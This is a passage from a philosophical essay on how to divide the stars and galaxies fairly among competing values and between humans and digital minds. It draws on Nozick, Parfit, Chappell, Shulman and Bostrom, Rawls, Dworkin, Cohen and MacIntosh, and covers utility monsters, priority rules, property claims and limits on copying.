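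The nightwatchman would have to be more powerful than anybody else in its star system, and it might have to monitor every large factory there. If all the copies shared a flaw, every settlement would have the same problem at once. Using different designs would avoid that, but would make it more likely that at least one was faulty. The rules might also be wrong, and could be very hard to change. Forethought says it would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow rules.

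The nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of space had carried the galaxies out of each other's reach. But then nothing would prevent a galaxy from being filled with suffering, or make Andy keep running copies of Earl.

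## Who has a fair claim to the matter

In a bargain, each side's share depends on what it could get without a deal, so a weak side can have a strong case and still get almost nothing. Supporters of the bliss value who are losing the negotiation might appeal to fairness instead. They could argue that bliss should get more galaxies because they want so many, or because a galaxy does more good producing bliss than producing anything else. Philosophers have examined both arguments, though usually as applied to food, income and wine.

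### The utility monster

If one being enjoyed everything vastly more than the rest of us do, we might produce the most enjoyment by giving it all the food in the world. Nozick, in *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, calls such beings *utility monsters*. They are a problem for utilitarianism because maximising total well-being seems to require us all to end up "in the monster's maw". Nozick himself thinks there are things we may not do to a person, however much good it would do.

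Rights protect people's bodies and perhaps their houses, but nobody owns the distant galaxies yet. Giving one to the utility monster wouldn't violate anybody's rights, so objecting to it requires a separate argument. Nozick also noticed that humans may be utility monsters relative to other animals. If people always gained more from eating an animal than the animal lost, maximizing total utility would nearly always mean sacrificing the animal.

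Parfit replied in 1984 that we can't imagine Nozick's monster. A small part of its resources would rescue billions of people from misery, so to outweigh that benefit, its life would have to be millions of times better than the best life we know of. If we can't picture such a life, we have little reason to trust our reaction to the story. But Parfit thought we could easily imagine another kind of utility monster, an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, like the one in the Repugnant Conclusion.

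His reply assumes that a monster must be extremely well off, but it doesn't have to be. To maximise a total, we only need to know how much the next unit of resources would add. A monster could be worse off than everyone else and still gain the most from each loaf of bread.

Maximizing total well-being can also give almost all resources to people who are ordinary apart from their long lives. Suppose everybody benefits equally from a given yearly income, and each extra dollar in a year helps less than the one before. Total well-being is then highest if every year of life gets the same income. If half the population lives for 100 years and the other half for a million, the short-lived half gets about 0.01% of the resources.

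In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Chappell doubts that more years can make a life arbitrarily good. It would seem foolish to trade fifty more good years for a coin flip between a hundred more and instant death, perhaps because a normal lifespan is long enough for the projects that matter most to us. Suffering doesn't seem to have a similar limit. So Chappell imagines an immortal being in constant agony and a large pile of unowned resources. Any resource that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare this being a year of torture.

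It seems right to give the whole pile to the being in agony, so one individual's interests can outweigh everyone else's. Chappell concludes that Nozick's story either misleads us because we can't really imagine it, or appeals to the familiar idea that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Neither explanation does much to support the bliss value. Nobody is suffering in an empty galaxy, so filling it with bliss doesn't relieve anyone.

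How much a utility monster would leave for the rest of us depends on how its gains compare with ours. Suppose a person with *r* units of resources has well-being 1 − e^(−*r*), so they gain 1 point per unit at first and less as they get more. If a monster always gains 0.01 points per unit, total well-being is highest when the person gets 4.6 units, enough for 99% of their maximum. But if the monster gains 1 point or more per unit, the person gets nothing. Barta (2021), in *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters*, similarly distinguishes monsters that take priority over other people at every stage from those that take priority only after other people have had something.

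### Why digital minds might have stronger claims

In Shulman and Bostrom's comparison, the energy that supports one human for a month supports ten digital minds for a year, or 120 months of life in total. This suggests that we should expect monsters that get more life from the same energy. If a month is worth about the same to a digital mind as to a human, digital minds gain far more than 1 point per unit on the scale above, and the total is highest when humans get nothing.

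Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways in which digital minds could become super-beneficiaries, so their argument doesn't depend on any single theory of what makes a life go well. If pleasure is what matters, a mind's designers could make its pleasures more intense than ours. Humans probably evolved to feel pain more intensely than pleasure, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, whereas no single meal is that important. Designers could build a digital mind without this imbalance.

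If satisfying wants is what matters, designers could create minds whose wants are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a wish for at least fourteen stars to exist. Some philosophers would say that such a silly wish doesn't count, but a digital mind could also want friendship and knowledge and find them in a virtual world using few resources. If friendship and knowledge are good in themselves, a digital mind could have more of both than we do, including deeper friendships that last far longer.

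The size of a mind could matter as well. If well-being grows more slowly than the resources needed to build a mind, many tiny minds would be best, and if it grows faster, a few gigantic ones would be. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a strange coincidence if the human brain were the ideal size.

A digital mind could buy faster hardware and fit more experience into the same year, nearly in proportion to what it spent, at least until it approached the limits of the technology. Even a rich human can't do this. Because the extra experience would go to a mind that already exists, even a person-affecting view, which gives no credit for creating new people, could require an enormous amount of matter if some existing people are digital.

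The essay *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that being easy to copy doesn't make any individual digital mind more efficient than a human at turning resources into well-being. Copying could soon let digital minds outnumber us, and together they might have more at stake than we do. But a million minds that each enjoy life as much as you do would outweigh you in the same way that a million people would.

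Limiting the number of digital minds would limit their claims if those claims are strong because there are so many of them. But it might not help if each mind is extraordinarily efficient, because one might then be enough to claim everything.

The same essay also gives reasons to doubt some of the claims about individual minds. A mind that never got bored might repeat one pleasure forever. That would be fine if only pleasure mattered, but not if a good life needs a balance of different things. It may also be impossible to compare the intensity of two minds' pleasures.

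Shulman and Bostrom separate the question of whether to create super-beneficiaries from what we would owe them afterwards. The philosopher Nicholas Agar has argued that the strength of their claims is a reason not to create them. Once they exist, a simple utilitarian would give them everything and let humanity die out if it was no longer useful. Under many other moral theories, people don't have to give away what they own, but they may still have to decide who gets the resources that nobody owns.

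### Priority for groups

If only well-being matters, it is hard to explain why replacing humanity would be bad. Suppose the resources that support one happy human could support ten digital minds, each with a hundred times as much well-being. Replacing the human with the ten raises both total and average well-being. It is also an improvement if we give extra weight to people who are badly off, because all ten are better off than the person they replace. Each replacement makes the world better by these standards, even if we continue until no humans remain.

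*Group prioritarianism*, a theory from 2024, avoids this conclusion by giving extra weight to groups that are badly off. We add up the well-being within each group, apply a function that rises more and more slowly to each total, and then add the results. Once digital minds as a group have an enormous amount of well-being, a small gain for humans counts for more than the same gain for digital minds.

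Suppose digital minds get 1,000 times as much well-being from each unit of resources, and the function is a square root. If humans get a share *x* and digital minds get *y*, we have to maximise

√*x* + √(1000*y*)

Suppose we multiply each group's matter by its efficiency, take the square root, and add the results. If digital minds are 1,000 times as efficient as humans, the total is highest when they get 1,000 times as much matter, so humans get about 0.1%. If digital minds are 10,000 times as efficient, humans get about 0.01%, the figure in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise. With a logarithm instead of a square root, efficiency makes no difference and each group gets half.

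The result depends heavily on a function that nobody knows how to choose. If we raise well-being to the power 0.9 instead of taking a square root, and digital minds are 1,000 times as efficient, humans get one part in 10²⁷. With 10²² stars available, that is a hundred-thousandth of one star, enough for about 100,000 people by Bostrom's estimate.

How we divide people into groups also matters. The square root of 1,000 is about 32, but the square roots of 500 and 500 add up to about 45. So we could apparently improve the world by splitting one group into two, for example by mildly oppressing everyone who is bald. To avoid this, the theory treats worlds that contain different groups as impossible to compare. Creating an oppressed group then makes the world neither better nor worse. The same is true of creating digital minds to share the world with humans, so under the theory we have no reason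 to create them.

These are serious problems, and supporters of bliss and knowledge could make them worse by arguing about whether they are separate groups. But the theory shows that people can care only about well-being without being committed to replacing humanity.

### Expensive tastes

Being hard to satisfy doesn't by itself entitle the bliss value to more matter. If fairness meant making everybody equally satisfied, people who needed caviar to be happy would get larger incomes than people who were happy with bread. Strictly equal satisfaction would also be absurd in the running example. Bliss and knowledge can't both rise above 0.5, so we would have to hold the living-people value down to 0.5, although one more piece of a star would satisfy it completely.

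John Rawls compared a person who is content with milk, bread and beans to one who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. He thought the second person has no claim to a larger share, because adults are partly responsible for their aims and can adjust them to what they can reasonably expect. For Rawls, fairness concerns the basic means everyone needs, such as rights, opportunities and income. On this view, someone who will be miserable unless every galaxy is full of bliss should plan a life, and perhaps a smaller project, around a fair share.

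Thomas Scanlon made a similar point with the example of a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man cares more about the monument than about food, but that doesn't mean other people should help him build it as readily as they would feed him. A galaxy-sized project seems more like the monument than the food.

Ronald Dworkin proposed a test for an equal division that doesn't require us to measure satisfaction. He imagined shipwreck survivors on an uninhabited island who each get the same number of clamshells and use them to bid for everything on it. According to Pomona College's *Dworkin Notes for September 24*, the result should pass the *envy test* (nobody would swap their bundle of goods for anyone else's), and the auction makes each bidder's share reflect what other people give up by not having it. Someone who loves a common fruit gets plenty of it,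 but a bidder who loves the only bottle of wine on the island has to outbid everyone else who wants it.

The bidders in such an auction for the stars must be people, because a value system can't bid. Suppose that 80% of the eight billion people alive support the living-people value, 15% support bliss and 5% support knowledge. Suppose also that all the stars are equally useful and everyone starts with the same number of clamshells. If the supporters of the living-people value bid only for the one star they need, the supporters of bliss get about 75% of the remaining stars and the supporters of knowledge get about 25%.

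Nobody envies anyone else in this division, because each supporter of bliss has as many stars as each supporter of knowledge, and the other people don't want any more. But dividing the stars equally among all eight billion people also passes the envy test, so we can't use that test alone to decide whether the majority should take stars it has no use for.

Dworkin wanted shares to depend on people's choices but not on their natural advantages. *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000) calls such shares "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive". Robeyns, in *On G. A. Cohen’s “On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice”*, notes that Dworkin counted internal resources as well as external ones, so a person's health or talent is part of what they have. The super-beneficiary's gift for turning energy into joy looks like a natural advantage, which weakens its claim to a larger share. On these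 grounds, any extra matter should probably go to people without that gift.

Cohen (1989), in *On the currency of egalitarian justice*, argued that Dworkin's theory doesn't fit its motivation. If the aim is to protect people from bad luck, an expensive taste can be bad luck just as a disability can. Cohen gives the example of Paul, who loves photography, and Fred, who loves fishing, which is cheaper. Paul can't help hating fishing, so he has a worse life than Fred through no fault of his own. Cohen would compensate Paul, but not someone who deliberately acquired an expensive taste while knowing the price.

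Dworkin had already allowed compensation for cravings that people wish they didn't have. He later argued that Cohen's view would amount to making everyone equally well off, since hardly anyone chooses their basic tastes.

Cohen's view may not help the bliss value. A woman convinced by an argument that twice as much bliss is twice as good didn't pick this belief for the amount of matter it requires, and she can't drop it just because galaxies are scarce, but she probably doesn't consider it bad luck. She thinks the belief is true and wouldn't take a pill to get rid of it, whereas Paul might be delighted to wake up loving fish.

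She could also reject the comparison with expensive tastes. She wants the galaxies full of bliss because she thinks that would be good, not because it would make her own life better, so compensating her with money would be beside the point. Rawls, Dworkin and Cohen offer theories of what people owe each other. Those theories can explain why she shouldn't get more than her fair share, but not whether the world would be better if she did.

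### Rules for dividing what nobody owns

The table gives the satisfaction level of each value when several rules of fairness are applied to the stars in the same example. The living are still split 80%, 15% and 5%. I assume that people can at least go on using the Sun, which is enough for the living-people value.

| Rule | Living people | Bliss | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| First possession, if supporters of bliss arrive first | 1 | nearly 1 | 0 |
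| Taking only what leaves enough and as good for others | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal shares per person, with no transfers | 1 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Equal shares, with unwanted stars passed on in proportion | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Priority to the worse off, counting each value once | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Priority to the worse off, counting each person once | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Enough for a good life for each person | 1 | not settled | not settled |

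**First possession** gives unowned things to whoever reaches them first. It is simple, and it rewards people for the trouble of getting there. But as Reason's *Space Is an Opportunity To Rethink Property Rights* points out, one person's property right can leave everyone else worse off, since they may no longer roam the land or pick its blackberries. If galaxies were allocated this way, a slightly faster rocket could determine who owns most of the matter we will ever reach.

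Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that control would go to the tiny number of people most willing and able to grab things. In *how to make the future better*, the concern starts within the solar system, where a country could turn a temporary lead into a permanent one by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Dividing the galaxies according to present wealth would have a similar effect, and *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality* (2026) opposes making such property rights permanent. The essay *on owning galaxies* doubts that today's property rights would last long enough to matter, and calls the idea that people will trade company shares for galaxies a failure of imagination.

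International law already restricts first possession. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to appropriate any part of outer space by claims of sovereignty, use, occupation, or any other means. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* describes a dispute about whether the treaty also bars private ownership of parts of space and of material extracted from them. It says the usual reading ruled out both until recently. Prindle Institute (2024) sees a case for sharing the profits of space mining with poorer countries, as the International Seabed Authority aims to do for seabed mining. It also warns that people have incompatible ideas about what space is for. The Navajo, for example, strongly oppose leaving human remains on the Moon.

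**The Lockean proviso** limits first possession. John Locke thought people could come to own land by working on it, as long as they left "enough, and as good" for others. Nozick asked whether an astronaut who clears a small area on Mars would own that area, the whole planet or the whole uninhabited universe.

When matter is scarce, the proviso seems to rule out every claim, as Nozick noticed. If Yusuf takes the last unclaimed star, he doesn't leave enough and as good for Zara, so he may not take it. But then whoever claimed a star just before him left Yusuf without one he could rightfully take, so that claim was wrong too. The same reasoning applies back to the first claim. Locke could ignore the problem because he thought of land as plentiful. Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2022) observes that Dworkin doesn't assume this, which is why his survivors need an auction.

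Nozick preferred a weaker condition, that other people must not be worse off than if the thing had stayed unowned. Under this condition, no one may take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever they like. With galaxies, it may permit almost anything or very little. If supporters of bliss take every galaxy, supporters of knowledge lose a great deal if they would have launched a rocket the following year, but nothing if they would never have built one. Nozick left no detailed guidance for such a case, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, he never developed the book's views further or answered its many critics.

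Under **equal shares**, everyone has the same claim to natural resources because nobody made them. Thomas Paine used this idea in 1797 to argue that landowners should fund a payment to every young adult. If 10²² stars were divided equally among eight billion people, each person would get 1.25 trillion.

Most people in the example have no use for their share. If they can't sell it or give it away, 80% of the matter is idle and the bliss value reaches only 0.15. Moorhouse and MacAskill raise this difficulty and add that some people might squander their share or use it for something harmful. Free trade would put more stars to use, but a few clever buyers could then end up owning most of the universe again. Applying the rule also requires deciding who gets a share, which may be the hardest part.

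**Priority to the worse off** gives a benefit more weight if the person who gets it has less. Philosophers usually apply this to people's lives, where it leads quickly to the one star that everyone needs. If we treat satisfaction levels as if they were well-being, we can extend it to the rest. Suppose we maximize the sum of the square roots of the levels. If we count each value once, bliss and knowledge get half each. If we count each supporter, bliss gets 90% because it has three times as many supporters, which is more than it got from equal shares.

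The earlier rule of raising the worst-off value as high as possible would still give half to each, however many supporters they had. But it would give more matter to values that are harder to satisfy. If the satisfaction of knowledge grew with the square of its share, knowledge would need 62% of the matter to be as satisfied as bliss with 38%. This is the problem of expensive tastes again. Chappell mentions a similar worry about people, in which a "Priority Monster" has a life so bad that the slightest relief for it could justify great harm to everyone else.

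Chappell also considers a case where priority conflicts with equal shares. One person's well-being is −220 and nine others are at −200. Each of ten resources could raise the first person by two points or any other person by one. Giving all ten to the first person brings everyone to −200, while giving one to each person leaves the first at −218 and the others at −199. It's hard to see why someone who has greater needs and benefits more from each resource should get the same as the rest, though some people prefer the equal split.

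### Enough for each

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987 that it isn't important for everyone to have the same, only for everyone to have enough. If enough means a long, free and healthy life, one star can provide that for everyone. This is a strong argument for allocating that much to the living-people value, but it doesn't settle how to use the other stars.

Supporters of bliss might reply that they *need* more. In *The Mutual Limitation of Needs as Bases of Moral Entitlements*, MacIntosh examines how far a need can justify a claim. He starts with the philosopher David Braybrooke's worry that if people are entitled to what they need to stay alive, ever more expensive medical technology could use up the resources that make life worth living. MacIntosh calls a person whose needs take everything a *needs monster*. An efficient needs monster would do better with the resources than anyone else, while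 an inefficient one would barely get by even with most of them.

He answers that needs limit each other, much as rights do. A community creates many needs by approving projects, since people then need the means to carry them out. It should approve only projects that its finite resources can support together. If meeting my supposed need would use up everything you require for yours, then either I don't really have that need or it doesn't entitle me to the resources.

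MacIntosh imagines a community that loves astronomy so much that it devotes most of its resources to keeping one astronomer alive until the end of the universe. This is fine if everybody agrees, but without that agreement she is a needs monster, and her needs don't automatically entitle her to the resources. Someone who wants every galaxy for bliss is in the same position. Needing all the matter can't justify giving all of it to both bliss and knowledge, so that need alone doesn't justify giving it all to either one.

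However, the rule allows more than one division. A project could use half the stars for bliss and half for knowledge, or 90% for bliss and 10% for knowledge. When equally pressing needs conflict, MacIntosh leaves the decision to a fair tie-breaking procedure, such as political negotiation.

His solution to the medical problem also requires us to believe that staying alive isn't an especially pressing need. He suggests that a life is a series of days filled with projects, and that the person on the expensive machine may only be going to the cinema tomorrow, just like you. Few people will accept this argument if their own mother depends on the machine to stay alive.

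We could avoid that step if galaxies were only good for monuments, but they may also let people live longer. According to *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality*, a thousand galaxies have about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, and so could support about a thousand times as many years of experience. If everyone needs as long a life as possible, nobody will ever have enough. We would then have to limit what counts as a need, and any limit would cut somebody's life short.

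### Equal shares when minds can be copied

Equal shares per person seem fair partly because people can't increase their numbers very quickly. A digital mind could copy itself in minutes. If every copy is a person with an equal claim, copying becomes a way to gain territory. In the example, supporters of bliss are 15% of the population. If copying made them ten times as numerous, they would be 64% of the population and get 64% of the stars, even though nobody had changed their mind.

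Everyone would have a reason to do the same, and the share per person would keep falling. Suppose there are eight billion humans and one digital mind, and the number of digital minds keeps doubling. After 107 doublings, there would be more than 10³² claimants. By Bostrom's figure, all the stars within reach couldn't support that many humans, so an equal share would be too small to keep a human alive.

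Copying could continue after that because a digital mind needs fewer resources than a human. If it needs a 120th as much, a share would become too small to support a copy after about seven more doublings. By then, each human would be entitled to less than a hundredth of a human subsistence income. If the number of digital minds doubled every month, the whole process would take less than ten years. In practice it would take much longer, since every copy needs hardware and most of the matter is very far away, but this would only delay the problem.

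Humans and digital minds could compete for resources on Earth long before anyone owned a galaxy. Shulman and Bostrom describe a government that pays everyone an equal basic income because machines have taken their jobs. As digital minds multiply, the payment falls towards what a digital mind needs, which is too little for a human to live on. Dividing the money to do the most good would be no better for humans, because the same sum might support a digital mind for a year or a person for a day.

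The critical essay *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* replies that fairness doesn't require equal payments. Many countries give disabled people benefits that others don't get, and hardly anyone considers this unjust. So humans could get more because they need more. This seems right, and it would protect humans if the number of digital minds stayed fixed, but if the number kept growing, even minds that each needed very little would eventually use up the budget.

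Some limit on copying therefore seems necessary. Besides the deposits for future offspring and the shared votes mentioned earlier, Shulman and Bostrom suggest a quota of permits to reproduce. We could also treat matter like votes and let copies divide their original's share. Then nobody would gain stars by copying themselves or shrink the other claimants' shares.

Under a rule like this, if one mind makes a million copies of itself, each copy gets a millionth of a share, although none of them asked to exist. Companies may also build many digital minds from scratch, and these would have no original whose share they could divide. They would start with nothing, because the universe would already belong to the people who happened to be alive when it was divided.

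Limits that apply only to digital minds would also look like discrimination. We would regard a quota on human births as a serious violation of people's freedom. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over equally deserving digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy, and they point out that people once defended many kinds of oppression with similar arguments. One could defend a preference for humans as loyalty to one's own community, just as countries give more help to their own citizens than to needier foreigners. But a digital mind that had been your adviser for twenty years might belong to your community more than a human stranger on another continent does.

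A better defence is that digital minds can differ from us in ways that matter morally. This defence wouldn't apply to a digital copy of a human brain, and it couldn't justify giving less to a mind with greater needs than ours. Shulman and Bostrom hold that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. The critical essay notes that this principle protects only conscious minds, so someone who thinks consciousness requires living neurons could accept it and still give digital minds nothing.

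The fairest limits would probably apply to everyone who can multiply quickly, digital or biological, including the humans in Shulman and Bostrom's example who have a baby every few minutes. But the same rule can affect people very differently. A limit of two children per decade would hardly bother most humans, while a mind that experiences a thousand years in each calendar year could have only two children in ten thousand years of its experience.
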